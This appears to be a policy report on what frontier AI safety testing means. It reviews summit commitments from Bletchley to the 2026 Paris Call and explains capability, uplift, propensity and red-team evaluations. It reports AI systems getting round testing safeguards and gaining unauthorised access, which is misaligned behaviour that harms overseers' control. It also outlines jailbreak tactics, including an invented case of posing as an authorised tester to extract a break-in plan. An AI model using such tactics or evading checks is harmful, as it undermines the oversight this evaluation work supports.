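# Safety testing of frontier AI: what it could mean in practice and what international agreements would have to specify

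## What governments and companies have promised to test

Safety testing of frontier AI examines the most capable AI models for the harm they could do, either through misuse or by acting in ways nobody intended. Governments and AI companies have promised such testing repeatedly since 2023, first at international summits and then, in autumn 2026, in an appeal by 22 political leaders, an accord at the White House and a declaration in Paris. None of these promises is law, although some legislatures have since passed binding rules. The promises use the same terms, and those terms cause much of the difficulty in judging whether anyone has kept them.

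### The words

"Frontier AI" means general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. A general-purpose model can draft a letter, repair a program and answer a question about chemistry, whereas older kinds of AI did one job. A coalition of experts from universities, think tanks and industry introduced the term in a July 2023 white paper. Some of them explained in Lawfare that it meant highly capable models whose abilities could severely threaten public safety, for instance by helping someone acquire weapons of mass destruction or by evading human control. Governments adopted the term four months later but mostly defined the frontier by comparison with the best existing models. Their definition is easier to apply because they can decide whether to test a model without first knowing whether it is dangerous.

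The policy texts switch freely between "model" and "system", although a test result for one does not automatically apply to the other. The model is the trained network, in practice a very large file of numbers that turns an input into an output. The system is what people use, and consists of the model, its instructions, its tools (such as a web browser or the ability to run code), the filters that block some requests, and whatever monitoring the company keeps on its users. One model can be part of many systems. A filter may stop a system from helping with a weapon even though the underlying model can still do so, and a tool may let a system do something that the model alone cannot.

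"Testing", the loosest of the terms, here covers any planned examination meant to support a claim about the harm a model or system could do. "Evaluation" usually means a defined set of tasks or measurements that yields a result, though diplomats tend to use the two words as synonyms. "Deployment" means putting a system into use. A company may give a model to a few chosen customers or its own staff before releasing it to the public, so the date meant by "before deployment" depends on which of these uses is in question.

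### Bletchley, and the statement beside the declaration

The British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The summit produced two texts, and accounts of it often conflate them.

Twenty-eight countries, including China, India and the United States, adopted the Bletchley Declaration along with the European Union, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, defines frontier AI to include general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", as well as narrow AI with harmful capabilities. The signatories affirmed that developers of such AI have a particularly strong responsibility for its safety, "including through systems for safety testing, through evaluations, and by other appropriate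 measures". They also put evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing and public-sector expertise on their future agenda, but no government committed in the declaration to test anything.

That came in a separate statement from a smaller session on 2 November, which the UK government published as *Safety Testing* (2023). Ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States) and the EU took part, but China did not. Ten named companies also took part, including Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Press reports at the time did not clearly distinguish this statement from the declaration. Axios's *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* credited the testing agreement to 27 governments, which is far closer to the number that joined the declaration.

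The statement of 2 November divides responsibility for testing between developers and governments. Developers are to "devise and conduct safety testing". Governments recognise an "increasing role" in seeing that external evaluations take place, under their own laws, for frontier models developed in their countries. Tests should take place before and after deployment and address potentially harmful capabilities, especially those that bear on national security, public safety and serious societal harm. Governments also plan to share the results with other countries where a model will be used, when they can do so "safely, securely and appropriately".

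Each of these clauses is open to interpretation. A government that "sees that" an evaluation happens may run it, commission it, or only check that somebody else did. Developers are to carry out safety testing "through evaluations, transparency, and other appropriate measures", so a company might argue that publishing a description of its model was part of the testing. The participants refer to assessing the risks of new "models" in one paragraph and ensuring the safety of frontier "systems" in the next, without choosing between the two terms. The governments planned to work towards shared methods and to develop shared standards "in due course". The statement contains nothing on what should happen if a model does badly.

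The hosts were more definite in public. Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, said that companies should not "mark their own homework" and spoke of governments and companies working together to test models before and after release, according to the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. In the same announcement, Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, was more guarded and said that voluntary commitments would not mean much without more accountability. Axios noted that the agreement was non-binding and that nobody had made clear which models would be tested or when.

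One part of the plan did have a date. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) to test models for the government, with the goal of having an evaluation process ready for the next generation of models, including those due for release in 2024.

### Seoul adds thresholds, Paris drops the subject

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Most were American, but they also included Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

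AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has an unofficial copy of the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies commit to assess the risks of their models or systems before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also commit to red-teaming (an adversarial search for failures) by both staff and outsiders. The larger novelty is that each company commits to set a threshold at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and to check whether a model has reached it. The company also commits not to develop or deploy a model at all if no measure can keep the risk below the threshold.

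Unlike the Bletchley statement, the Seoul text attaches a consequence to a bad result. But each company chooses its own threshold, with input from governments "as appropriate". It also chooses the tests and judges how much risk remains once its safeguards are in place. It should consider outside evaluations, again "as appropriate", but it promises only to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part, so a company that involved nobody and said so would have kept that promise. The companies also reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided they say so publicly and give reasons.

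The Seoul definition of the frontier follows Bletchley's but leaves out narrow AI and the word "today's". The second omission matters because it affects which models count. If "today" was November 2023, many unremarkable models of 2026 fall under the Bletchley definition. The Seoul wording suggests that the frontier moves, in which case a model leaves the category when better ones appear, even though it is no less able to do harm.

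Governments also made promises at Seoul. The text in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) shows that the leaders who agreed the declaration represented the same ten countries and the EU as the testing statement six months earlier. A day later, 27 governments and the EU signed a ministerial statement. Computer Weekly reported in *AI Seoul Summit* that under this statement they would identify shared thresholds for unacceptable risk and develop interoperable safety testing regimes, meaning that one country could use another's test results. They hoped to have proposals on thresholds ready for the next summit, in France.

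The statement from that summit, held in Paris in February 2025, includes no duty to test. The version issued by Canada's Prime Minister's Office, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), lists priorities concerning access to AI, innovation, labour markets, sustainability and international coordination. The word "safe" appears among them alongside "open", "inclusive" and "ethical". Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the British institute, told Transformer for its article *Leaked* that an earlier, leaked draft had nothing concrete on government testing of AI systems. Transformer also found no mention of the Seoul thresholds in the draft.

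Sixty-one countries, including China and India, signed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain did not, according to Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*. At the summit, the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, warned against regulation that would hold the technology back. The British government objected that the statement gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with the harder questions of national security. Britain had launched the testing agenda, which was almost absent from the statement. India took over as host for the February 2026 summit in New Delhi.

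### The promises of autumn 2026

By September 2026, the case for testing rested partly on actual incidents. On 21 September, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), an appeal that cites AI systems that had recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. The appeal, published on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland, has 22 signatories: leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries, including two from Finland, and the president of the European Commission.

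The signatories call on companies to develop safety protocols "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. A company can make testing mandatory only for itself, however, and no signatory undertakes to legislate. Governments are to coordinate common standards, and UN members are to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Hindustan Times (2026) pointed out that the appeal neither specifies those thresholds nor creates a mandatory global testing regime.

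The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. Their absence matters for testing because the 2023 statement gave each country the task of securing external evaluations of models developed there, and 11 of the 16 companies on the first Seoul list are headquartered in one of those four countries. On 22 September, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*.

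A week later, on 29 September, Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and with Greg Brockman of OpenAI. On the same day, he ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, which quotes the document at length, uses the phrase "morally binding".

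Each company promises four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models (alignment being, roughly, whether a model acts as its makers intend) during training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats;
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work;
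- a board committee that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

Under this wording, the outside auditor examines the company's controls. The company's own monitoring covers whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, and an auditor could truthfully report that this monitoring operates as intended without ever questioning the model. The quoted passage also does not require a company to have a result before releasing a model. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, and that the companies will meet regularly to work out standards. An earlier American measure came closer to testing before release. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary arrangement under which the government would scrutinise frontier models before public release, according to the law firm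 Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

The Paris Call for AI safety and security followed on 9 November, after the French president, Emmanuel Macron, convened a meeting of about fifty participants. Governments and developers signed it together, as they had the Bletchley statement. Its commitments on testing, which ABC Color reports from a French presidency communiqué, are the most detailed in any of the autumn texts. The signatories will build a common framework for evaluating and managing the risks of frontier models, using the work of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies. Evaluations will focus on loss of control over AI systems and on malicious use, particularly for cyberattacks and for nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. Non-sensitive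 results will go into a public repository in standard formats. Developers promise to allow qualified independent experts to evaluate their systems and to build in ways of interrupting them.

Six countries signed the declaration, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* and BetaKit. They were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. BetaKit reports that ten AI companies also signed, including Anthropic, Mistral, OpenAI and Canada's Cohere, but that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not. Global News, in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, also lists Japan as an endorser. Japan attended the meeting, which may explain the discrepancy. Its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed there that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, Libnanews reported in *International security of the AI* (2026).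 That position fits awkwardly with a common framework.

The communiqué sets no timetable or sanctions, as Libnanews also observed. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the University of Ottawa's Centre for Law, Technology and Society, told Global News that he had nothing against the content but that it would not work without regulators to follow it up. His objection applies to every text in the series. Even a regulator would have difficulty judging compliance, because the framework for doing so is itself one of the things promised.

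Britain took part in the Paris meeting but is not on the list of six. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has since asked the AI Security Institute to work with industry on new international standards and said that independent experts should be able to test the most advanced models, according to El Balad's 1 December report, *كندا*. He intends to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

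China signed the Bletchley Declaration and the 2025 Paris statement, neither of which committed a government to test anything. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a new dialogue between the two governments to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He said Washington expected the two sides to "exchange best practices" on how to evaluate and test advanced models before release. This is only one side's expectation, and such an exchange would not commit either government to run a test or share results with the other.

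### What would count as having tested

The table sets the texts side by side. None of them is legally binding.

| Text | Who made it | Who tests | What, and when | What follows from a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including China; New Zealand later | Developers | Frontier AI; no moment given | Nothing stated |
| Testing statement, 2 November 2023 | 10 countries, the EU, 10 companies | Developers; governments see that external evaluations happen | Harmful capabilities, before and after deployment | Governments share outcomes where appropriate |
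| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, more later | Companies; outsiders "as appropriate" | Severe risks, before deployment and sometimes during training | No development or deployment if risk stays above the company's own threshold |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | 61 countries, without the US and Britain | No tester among the stated priorities | No testing duty among the stated priorities | Nothing among the stated priorities |
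| Call for Control, 21 September 2026 | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | Companies and independent evaluators | Frontier models, before deployment | States might convene if a model crosses a threshold, none yet set |
| White House Accord, 29 September 2026 | Trump and six companies | Companies; an outside auditor checks their controls | Capabilities, alignment and controls, during training and deployment | The company fixes the problems found |
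| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | 6 countries, 10 AI companies, civil society groups | Qualified independent experts, within a framework still to come | Malicious use and loss of control | Non-sensitive results go into a public repository |
| Bessent's remarks, November 2026 | The US Treasury secretary | Nobody named | Exchange of testing practices for models before release | Nothing stated |

Suppose a developer gives a contractor access to an early version of a model for three days. The contractor asks it a few hundred biology questions and writes a favourable note. A month later the developer releases a further-trained version that can browse the web and run code, and reports that it carried out pre-deployment testing with independent evaluation. A government that had expected its own institute to spend weeks with the finished system replies that no such testing took place. Both can cite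 the Call for Control and most of the other texts, because those texts do not settle what counts as testing.

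## Deciding what a test is meant to show

The developer and the government in that dispute disagree about time, access and the version of the model, but neither has said what the testing was meant to show. A few hundred biology questions may support a claim about the model's knowledge of biology, but they provide almost no evidence that its filters work, no matter who asks them or how long the testing lasts.

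Government testing bodies now tell outside evaluators to decide first what a test is meant to show. In its July 2026 guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run anything. They should then define the "measurement construct", the particular ability or concept they want to measure, such as the ability to answer graduate-level science questions. That definition limits what anyone can claim from the result. Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues argue in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems’ Capabilities* that testers must define the context of use and the metric with the same care.

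A claim about a model is testable if a tester can tell from it what to build and what result would prove it wrong. "Without its safeguards, the model can break into a typical small company's network in at least half of its attempts" meets this standard, but "The model is dangerous in cyberattacks" is too vague to test.

### Five claims and the tests that bear on them

People who promise safety testing usually have one or more of five claims in mind, and each calls for different evidence.

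| Claim | Kind of test | What the tester observes | What would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do the harmful thing | Capability evaluation | Success on tasks that resemble the harm, after a serious effort to draw out the model's ability | The model completes the tasks |
| People gain little from its help | Uplift study | People with the model compared with people without it | People with the model do clearly better |
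| Its safeguards hold | Red-teaming of the safeguards | Attempts to get harmful help from the system as users will have it | A way round that works |
| It does not tend to act harmfully unprompted | Propensity evaluation | How often it acts harmfully when it could and nobody has asked it to | Harmful acts in the course of ordinary tasks |
| The whole system is safe enough in a stated use | No single test; a safety case, which argues from all the evidence | Test results together with facts about users, monitoring and the company | A gap in the argument that matters for that use |

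A model that fails to carry out an attack from start to finish may still help someone else succeed, by getting them past the one step they could not manage alone. A model may also score well on a set of tasks but add little for people who already have good software and a search engine.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google assessed the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks of its Gemini models by asking experts to judge whether the models could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions. This tested what the models know. It could not show how much the answers would help an attacker, because nobody tried to use them. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for AI in general. A benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks with a score, can measure how often a system gives the most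 accurate answer, but finding out whether AI assistants improve the quality of work requires a study of people using them.

Once a model can do harm or help someone else do it, it becomes important whether its safeguards hold. American policy for a time treated a model's abilities separately from its safeguards. *Executive Order 14110*, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, defined a class of models partly by their performance at dangerous tasks, such as making it much easier for non-experts to acquire biological weapons. A model belonged to the class even if it reached users with technical safeguards. The separation makes sense because a developer can change a filter in an afternoon, and a thief who copies the model's files can run it without the filter.

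Propensity evaluations test for harm that no user intends. A filter that looks for malicious requests may miss such harm, for example when a model takes a damaging shortcut during an ordinary task.

Most governments care mainly about whether a whole system is safe enough, and tests of the model cover only part of that question. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns of "abstraction errors", in which someone examines one component and draws a conclusion about the entire system or company. The audits it proposes include a company's information security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. The paper also points out that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer adjusts the model or its software and users change their habits. A claim that a system is safe enough therefore needs to specify the use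 it covers and the conditions under which it lapses.

### Red-teaming, capability evaluation and safety testing

Officials often treat these three terms as near synonyms, and specialists are not much stricter. In *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reports on a workshop it held in December 2024 with people from academia, government and industry. CSET found the distinction between red-teaming and eliciting a model's capabilities particularly unclear, with people often using the terms interchangeably. But the practices differ in what testers are trying to find out, how they work, when they stop and what they may conclude.

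Red-teaming is meant to show whether a failure exists. Testers search for one and adapt when the model refuses, by rewording the request, changing language or breaking the task into innocent-looking pieces. They stop when they find a failure or run out of time. Vaccaro and colleagues object that many exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, so nobody learns whether anyone could have used it. The reports also rarely include a baseline of what the same person could have done with ordinary web searches.

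A single successful attack proves that safeguards can fail, but a run of failed attacks proves much less. Suppose red-teamers make 300 attempts and the safeguards stop them all. If those attempts were independent and a random sample of everything attackers will try, the testers could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of attacks would succeed (the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts). A service facing 100,000 attacks a month might still see nearly 1,000 succeed. Red-team attempts are also not a random sample, since real attackers are more numerous, have more time and share the tricks that work. CSET therefore describes red-teaming results as a snapshot under specific conditions, and complains that people often hear "we will red-team this AI model for safety" as an assurance that the model will be safe afterwards.

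Capability evaluation measures how well a model performs. Testers choose the tasks and the scoring in advance, give the model as much help as the question requires, and stop when it has attempted every task the planned number of times. They can extend the resulting success rate to similar tasks if they selected the tasks fairly and drew out the model's real ability, since poor elicitation can make a capable model look harmless.

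A capability score, even a perfect one, is not evidence about safety on its own. A security firm might buy a model because it solves 60 per cent of a set of hacking exercises, and use it to find its clients' weak points before criminals do. The score becomes evidence about danger only when someone specifies who would attack whom, whether the exercises resemble that attack, and what the attacker could do already. Judging the safety of a product also requires knowing which safeguards keep the attacker from using the model's ability, and how well they work. Even scores on safety benchmarks often rise with a model's general ability, according to research cited by Vaccaro and colleagues, which lets a company present ordinary technical progress as progress in safety, a practice critics call "safetywashing".

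Safety testing checks whether a claim about harm is supported well enough for somebody to act on it. It has no method of its own, so testers may use red-teaming, capability evaluation and other methods. They can stop when the evidence is good enough for the decision. Unless someone fixes the claim and the standard of evidence beforehand, the developer can stop testing whenever it likes and a critic can always ask for another test.

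### How "red-teaming" came to mean so much

The term "red team" comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. But an interviewee in The Parallax's *Why cybersecurity’s future may be in the hands of the devil’s advocate* dates the phrase to the 1960s and derives the colour from the Soviet Red Army. During the Cold War, American strategists had a red team play the Soviet Union to find flaws in their own plans.

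Computer specialists took up the practice, at first under another name. In 1971 the US Air Force contracted James Anderson to run "tiger teams" against its Multics operating systems, according to The CyberWire. Majumdar and colleagues place the National Security Agency's first red teams in the 1980s. The meaning of the term became fairly stable in this field. WTOP's *America 250 red teaming* (2026) paraphrases the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's definition of a red team as a group with authority to simulate attacks on an organisation's systems. Such a team has a specific target, and everyone can usually agree on whether it got in.

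Defence analysts were less settled on what red teaming meant. A review from NDU Press (2017) contrasts two definitions that were in use before anyone applied the term to chatbots. The more common one was viewing a problem from an adversary's perspective. Micah Zenko, in the book under review, also included simulations, probes for vulnerabilities and alternative analysis, which could all be used to understand one's own institution as well as a competitor.

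Executive Order 14110 widened the term further, defining AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in AI. It expected much of this work to be done under controlled conditions with the developer's help. Testers would "most often" use adversarial methods, but did not have to. The flaws could include discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour as well as risks of misuse, so almost any organised search for faults in an AI system would qualify. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* noted that this definition went well beyond the usual security meaning.

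Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). His own voluntary arrangement of June 2026 puts the government's review within 30 days of public release, down from 90 in an earlier version, according to The Record's *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order*. The working definition that Majumdar and colleagues gave in July 2025, after the revocation, is almost the same as the order's, including the controlled environment and the developer's collaboration.

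Criticism of red-teaming began before Biden signed the executive order. In August 2023, more than 2,200 people attacked eight language models in 50-minute slots during a public exercise at DEF CON, a hacker conference in the United States. Friedler, Singh and colleagues (2023) describe the exercise in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*. The organisers had set 21 challenges in advance, and the judges accepted about half of all submissions. One challenge was to make a model reveal a hidden credit card number, and over a thousand submissions succeeded. Some participants said the exercise was not red-teaming at all, because a fixed list of challenges ruled out discovering a problem nobody had thought of. Friedler and colleagues concluded that the method works when everyone can agree on what counts as a failure, as with the card number, and works badly for contested qualities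 such as fairness. They also warned against using it as a seal of approval.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six red-teaming exercises, most of them by AI companies, and 104 research papers, and found that practices varied widely. Some teams were made up of hand-picked experts, others of paid crowdworkers or conference visitors, and others of language models. Crowd testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, whereas two of the exercises involved six or seven months of work before release. Some researchers assumed that attackers could only type requests, while others assumed that they could tamper with the training data. A few early efforts called red-teaming were mainly open-ended explorations of what a model could do. All six exercises found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision against release.

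Because of these differences, a clean result from a crowd tester with 50 minutes does not show the same thing as one from a team of specialists with six months, and a reader told only that a company "red-teamed" its model cannot tell which kind of test it ran. Feffer and colleagues still see value in red-teaming, since in every case it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They object to offering it as an answer to every regulatory worry, which they say verges on "security theater".

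Researchers have since published plenty of advice on red-teaming but have not agreed on a definition. Feffer and colleagues listed questions that any exercise should answer, including which version of the model the team attacked, which threat it considered, what counted as success and who would see the report. Participants at CSET's workshop later acknowledged that the field still had no best practices. They generally agreed that red-teaming involves adversarial methods, although CSET adds that some red-teamers and researchers dispute that it always does. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) favours realistic attacks on complete systems over tests of models alone, but acknowledges that many questions about method remain open. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 26 interviews and three public events.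 According to the MacArthur Foundation's summary in *Red-Teaming for Public Interest AI*, one of its two main observations is that red-teaming is more useful during a system's development than after the system is finished.

### What the Network left out

The most useful evidence of how much "testing" can cover is a list of omissions. The Network confined its July 2026 guidance to automated evaluations, in which software grades the model's answers, and most of those measure capability. It set aside six other kinds of evaluation:

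- safeguard or red-team testing;
- agentic evaluations, in which a model uses tools and works through long tasks;
- assessments that need a specialist to judge whether the model performs at a professional level;
- propensity evaluations;
- human uplift studies;
- open-world evaluations, an emerging field that sets tasks in real rather than simulated surroundings.

The guidance also leaves out how to build a new test and how to interpret the results. The Network had good reasons for the narrow scope, since automated evaluations are probably the first that a new testing organisation will run, and it suggests combining them with other kinds. But an evaluator who followed every instruction would still get no direct evidence on three of the five claims in the table above: whether people gain from the model's help, whether its safeguards hold and how it behaves unprompted. The evaluator would also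 have only part of the evidence on what the model can do. Even all six omitted kinds of evaluation together would not establish that a system is safe enough in a stated use, because that also depends on who the users are and what the company does when something goes wrong.

### One model, four answers

Tests of the same model can disagree even when no one has made a mistake. In an invented case, a developer wants to know whether its new model will help criminals of modest skill break into small companies' networks and encrypt their files for ransom. CSET observes that how much a model helps an attacker depends on the attacker's expertise, how they use the model and which network they are attacking. The developer's four tests treat those factors differently.

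Engineers first switch off the safeguards, connect the model to hacking tools, give it a large computing budget and have it attack 50 simulated company networks. It breaks into 30 of them, which shows that it can carry out this kind of attack.

For an uplift study, the developer recruits 400 volunteers with modest skills and asks them to attack similar networks. All of them have a search engine and existing software, and half also have the model, again without safeguards, in an ordinary chat window. Of the 200 volunteers with the model, 54 break in, compared with 50 of the 200 without it. Dividing the success rate with the model by the rate without it, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, gives a ratio of 1.08, where 1 would mean no gain. Allowing for chance, the real effect probably lies between a loss of 7 percentage points and a gain of 11. The volunteers gain little from the model. The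 engineers got much more out of it because they knew how to connect it to tools and let it run, while the volunteers asked questions and copied commands by hand.

A team of security specialists then attacks the finished product with its safeguards on. The product refuses their requests for eight days. On the ninth, they get past the safeguards by posing as a firm with permission to test a network, and the product gives them a complete plan for a break-in.

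Last, the developer gives the model 1,000 routine maintenance jobs on a simulated network, each of which it could finish sooner by breaking into a neighbouring machine. It never does, so it shows no tendency to attack unprompted. By the same calculation as for the 300 failed attacks, the true rate of break-ins in jobs like these is probably below 0.3 per cent.

If a minister asks whether the model passed its cyber test, yes and no are both truthful answers. Which of the four results matters most depends on what the developer plans to do with the model. If it will sell access to the public, the break-in on the ninth day should worry him most, because a skilled gang could combine that trick with the engineers' methods, and the uplift study included nobody of that kind. If the developer will publish the model's files for anyone to download, the safeguards hardly matter, because users could remove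 them. If the model will only maintain the developer's own network, with no outside users, the 1,000 maintenance jobs are the test closest to its actual work.

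## Measuring what a model can do

The engineers in that example counted 30 break-ins in 50 simulated networks, but they could have counted far fewer or far more with the same model. The score in a capability evaluation depends on the tasks, how much help and computing power the model gets, how many attempts it gets, and what the evaluator does when the model breaks the rules.

Two government documents cover these choices. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's testing body, released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, and asked for comments on it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The Network built on that draft in its July 2026 guidance. Both documents start with the purpose of the evaluation and the choice of tasks, then explain how to run the test, and the American draft also covers analysing and reporting results.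 Both are about automated evaluations, though the Network notes that much of its advice also applies to tool-using agents, the subject of most of the cyber evidence below.

### From a claim to a set of tasks

Once evaluators have defined the ability they want to measure, they have to explain why the chosen tasks require it. Keller, Steed and Bergman's *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* gives an example of a claim that falls short, one about mathematical reasoning that rests only on a model's accuracy on maths problems. Cyber testing has a similar gap. Many tests use capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a small prepared system and retrieve a hidden string of characters, the "flag". Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a large set of them, but its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that even the expert-level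 exercises test skills in isolation, whereas a real attack chains dozens of steps across several machines.

The tasks also need to be of the right difficulty, because a test on which every model scores close to zero or close to 100 per cent does not show which models are more capable. A human baseline helps interpret the scores, since 10 per cent may be a strong result on tasks that most professionals fail.

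Test tasks can become too easy within a year or so. No model could complete AISI's expert-level exercises before April 2025. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by spring 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in the suite on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. Each of the six would take a human expert eight hours or more. These results show that the models can handle tasks of this length, but not where they begin to fail.

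A high score may also mean that the questions were in the model's training data. The Network advises evaluators to keep questions or answers private for this reason, and NIST, CAISI's parent body, is setting up a programme that tests models on unreleased data. An evaluator who has only public tasks can write a few new ones of similar difficulty. If the model does much worse on the new tasks, the public ones were probably in its training data.

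### Drawing out the ability

A model often fails at something it could do with a better prompt or the right tool. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists several remedies. Evaluators can prompt the model to break a task into parts, give it a command line, have it produce several answers and pick the best, or let several copies criticise one another's work. They can also use a scaffold, a program that guides the model through repeated rounds of action and correction. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as using five to twenty times more training compute. An evaluator who only types questions into a plain chat window may therefore greatly underestimate what the model can do.

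How much effort testers should put into elicitation depends on the claim they want to support. AISI tries to match its elicitation to the skill, knowledge and computing resources of particular kinds of attacker. Heavy elicitation would overstate what a novice could get from the model, but a claim that nobody could use the model for an attack requires at least as much effort as a skilled and well-funded group would put in.

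A model's score depends on how the evaluator counts refusals. If a model refuses 40 of 100 tasks and solves 30 of the other 60, it scores 30 per cent if refusals count as failures and 50 per cent if the evaluator leaves them out. Neither figure shows how it would have done on the 40 tasks it refused. The Network asks evaluators to record whether safeguards were on, and why. It also warns that the same model may have different capabilities depending on the provider, for instance because one provider serves a compressed version or one with room for less text. Evaluators can detect this before the main test by comparing a few answers with the developer's published scores.

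Elicitation can also inflate a score. If evaluators keep adjusting prompts until the model does well on a set of tasks, the final score partly reflects how well the prompts fit those tasks. The Network considers this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the items into three separate sets:

- an exploratory set of two to five items, for trying things out by hand;
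- a tuning set, typically 70 to 80 per cent of the items, for adjusting prompts and settings;
- an evaluation set, typically 20 to 30 per cent, which nobody looks at until the tuning is over.

The engineers might have explored 3 of their 50 networks, tuned on 35 and kept 12 for the final score. If the model then broke into 7 of the 12, its observed success rate would be 58 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates that fit the result) of 28 to 85 per cent. A result of 30 out of 50 gives a narrower interval, 45 to 74 per cent, but that result means little if the engineers adjusted their methods on the same 50 networks. The Network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb, because the number of items in each set matters more than the proportions. A team with few good tasks would probably do better to tune on public exercises and save all its private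 tasks for the final score.

### The computing budget

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An agent uses tokens as it plans, runs commands and corrects its mistakes, and the evaluator has to stop it at some point. A low token limit makes the test cheaper, but some attempts are then scored as failures because the agent was stopped before it finished.

For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI worked with the security company Irregular and allowed models up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent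 with 50 million, a gain of a little over 5 points per doubling. At that rate, going from 50 million to 100 million tokens adds about as much as going from 2 million to 4 million, but takes 50 million extra tokens instead of 2 million.

A government can still afford these budgets. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Its exercise suite in a later paper had 71 tasks. At the same average cost, five attempts at each task would cost about $3,550 per model.

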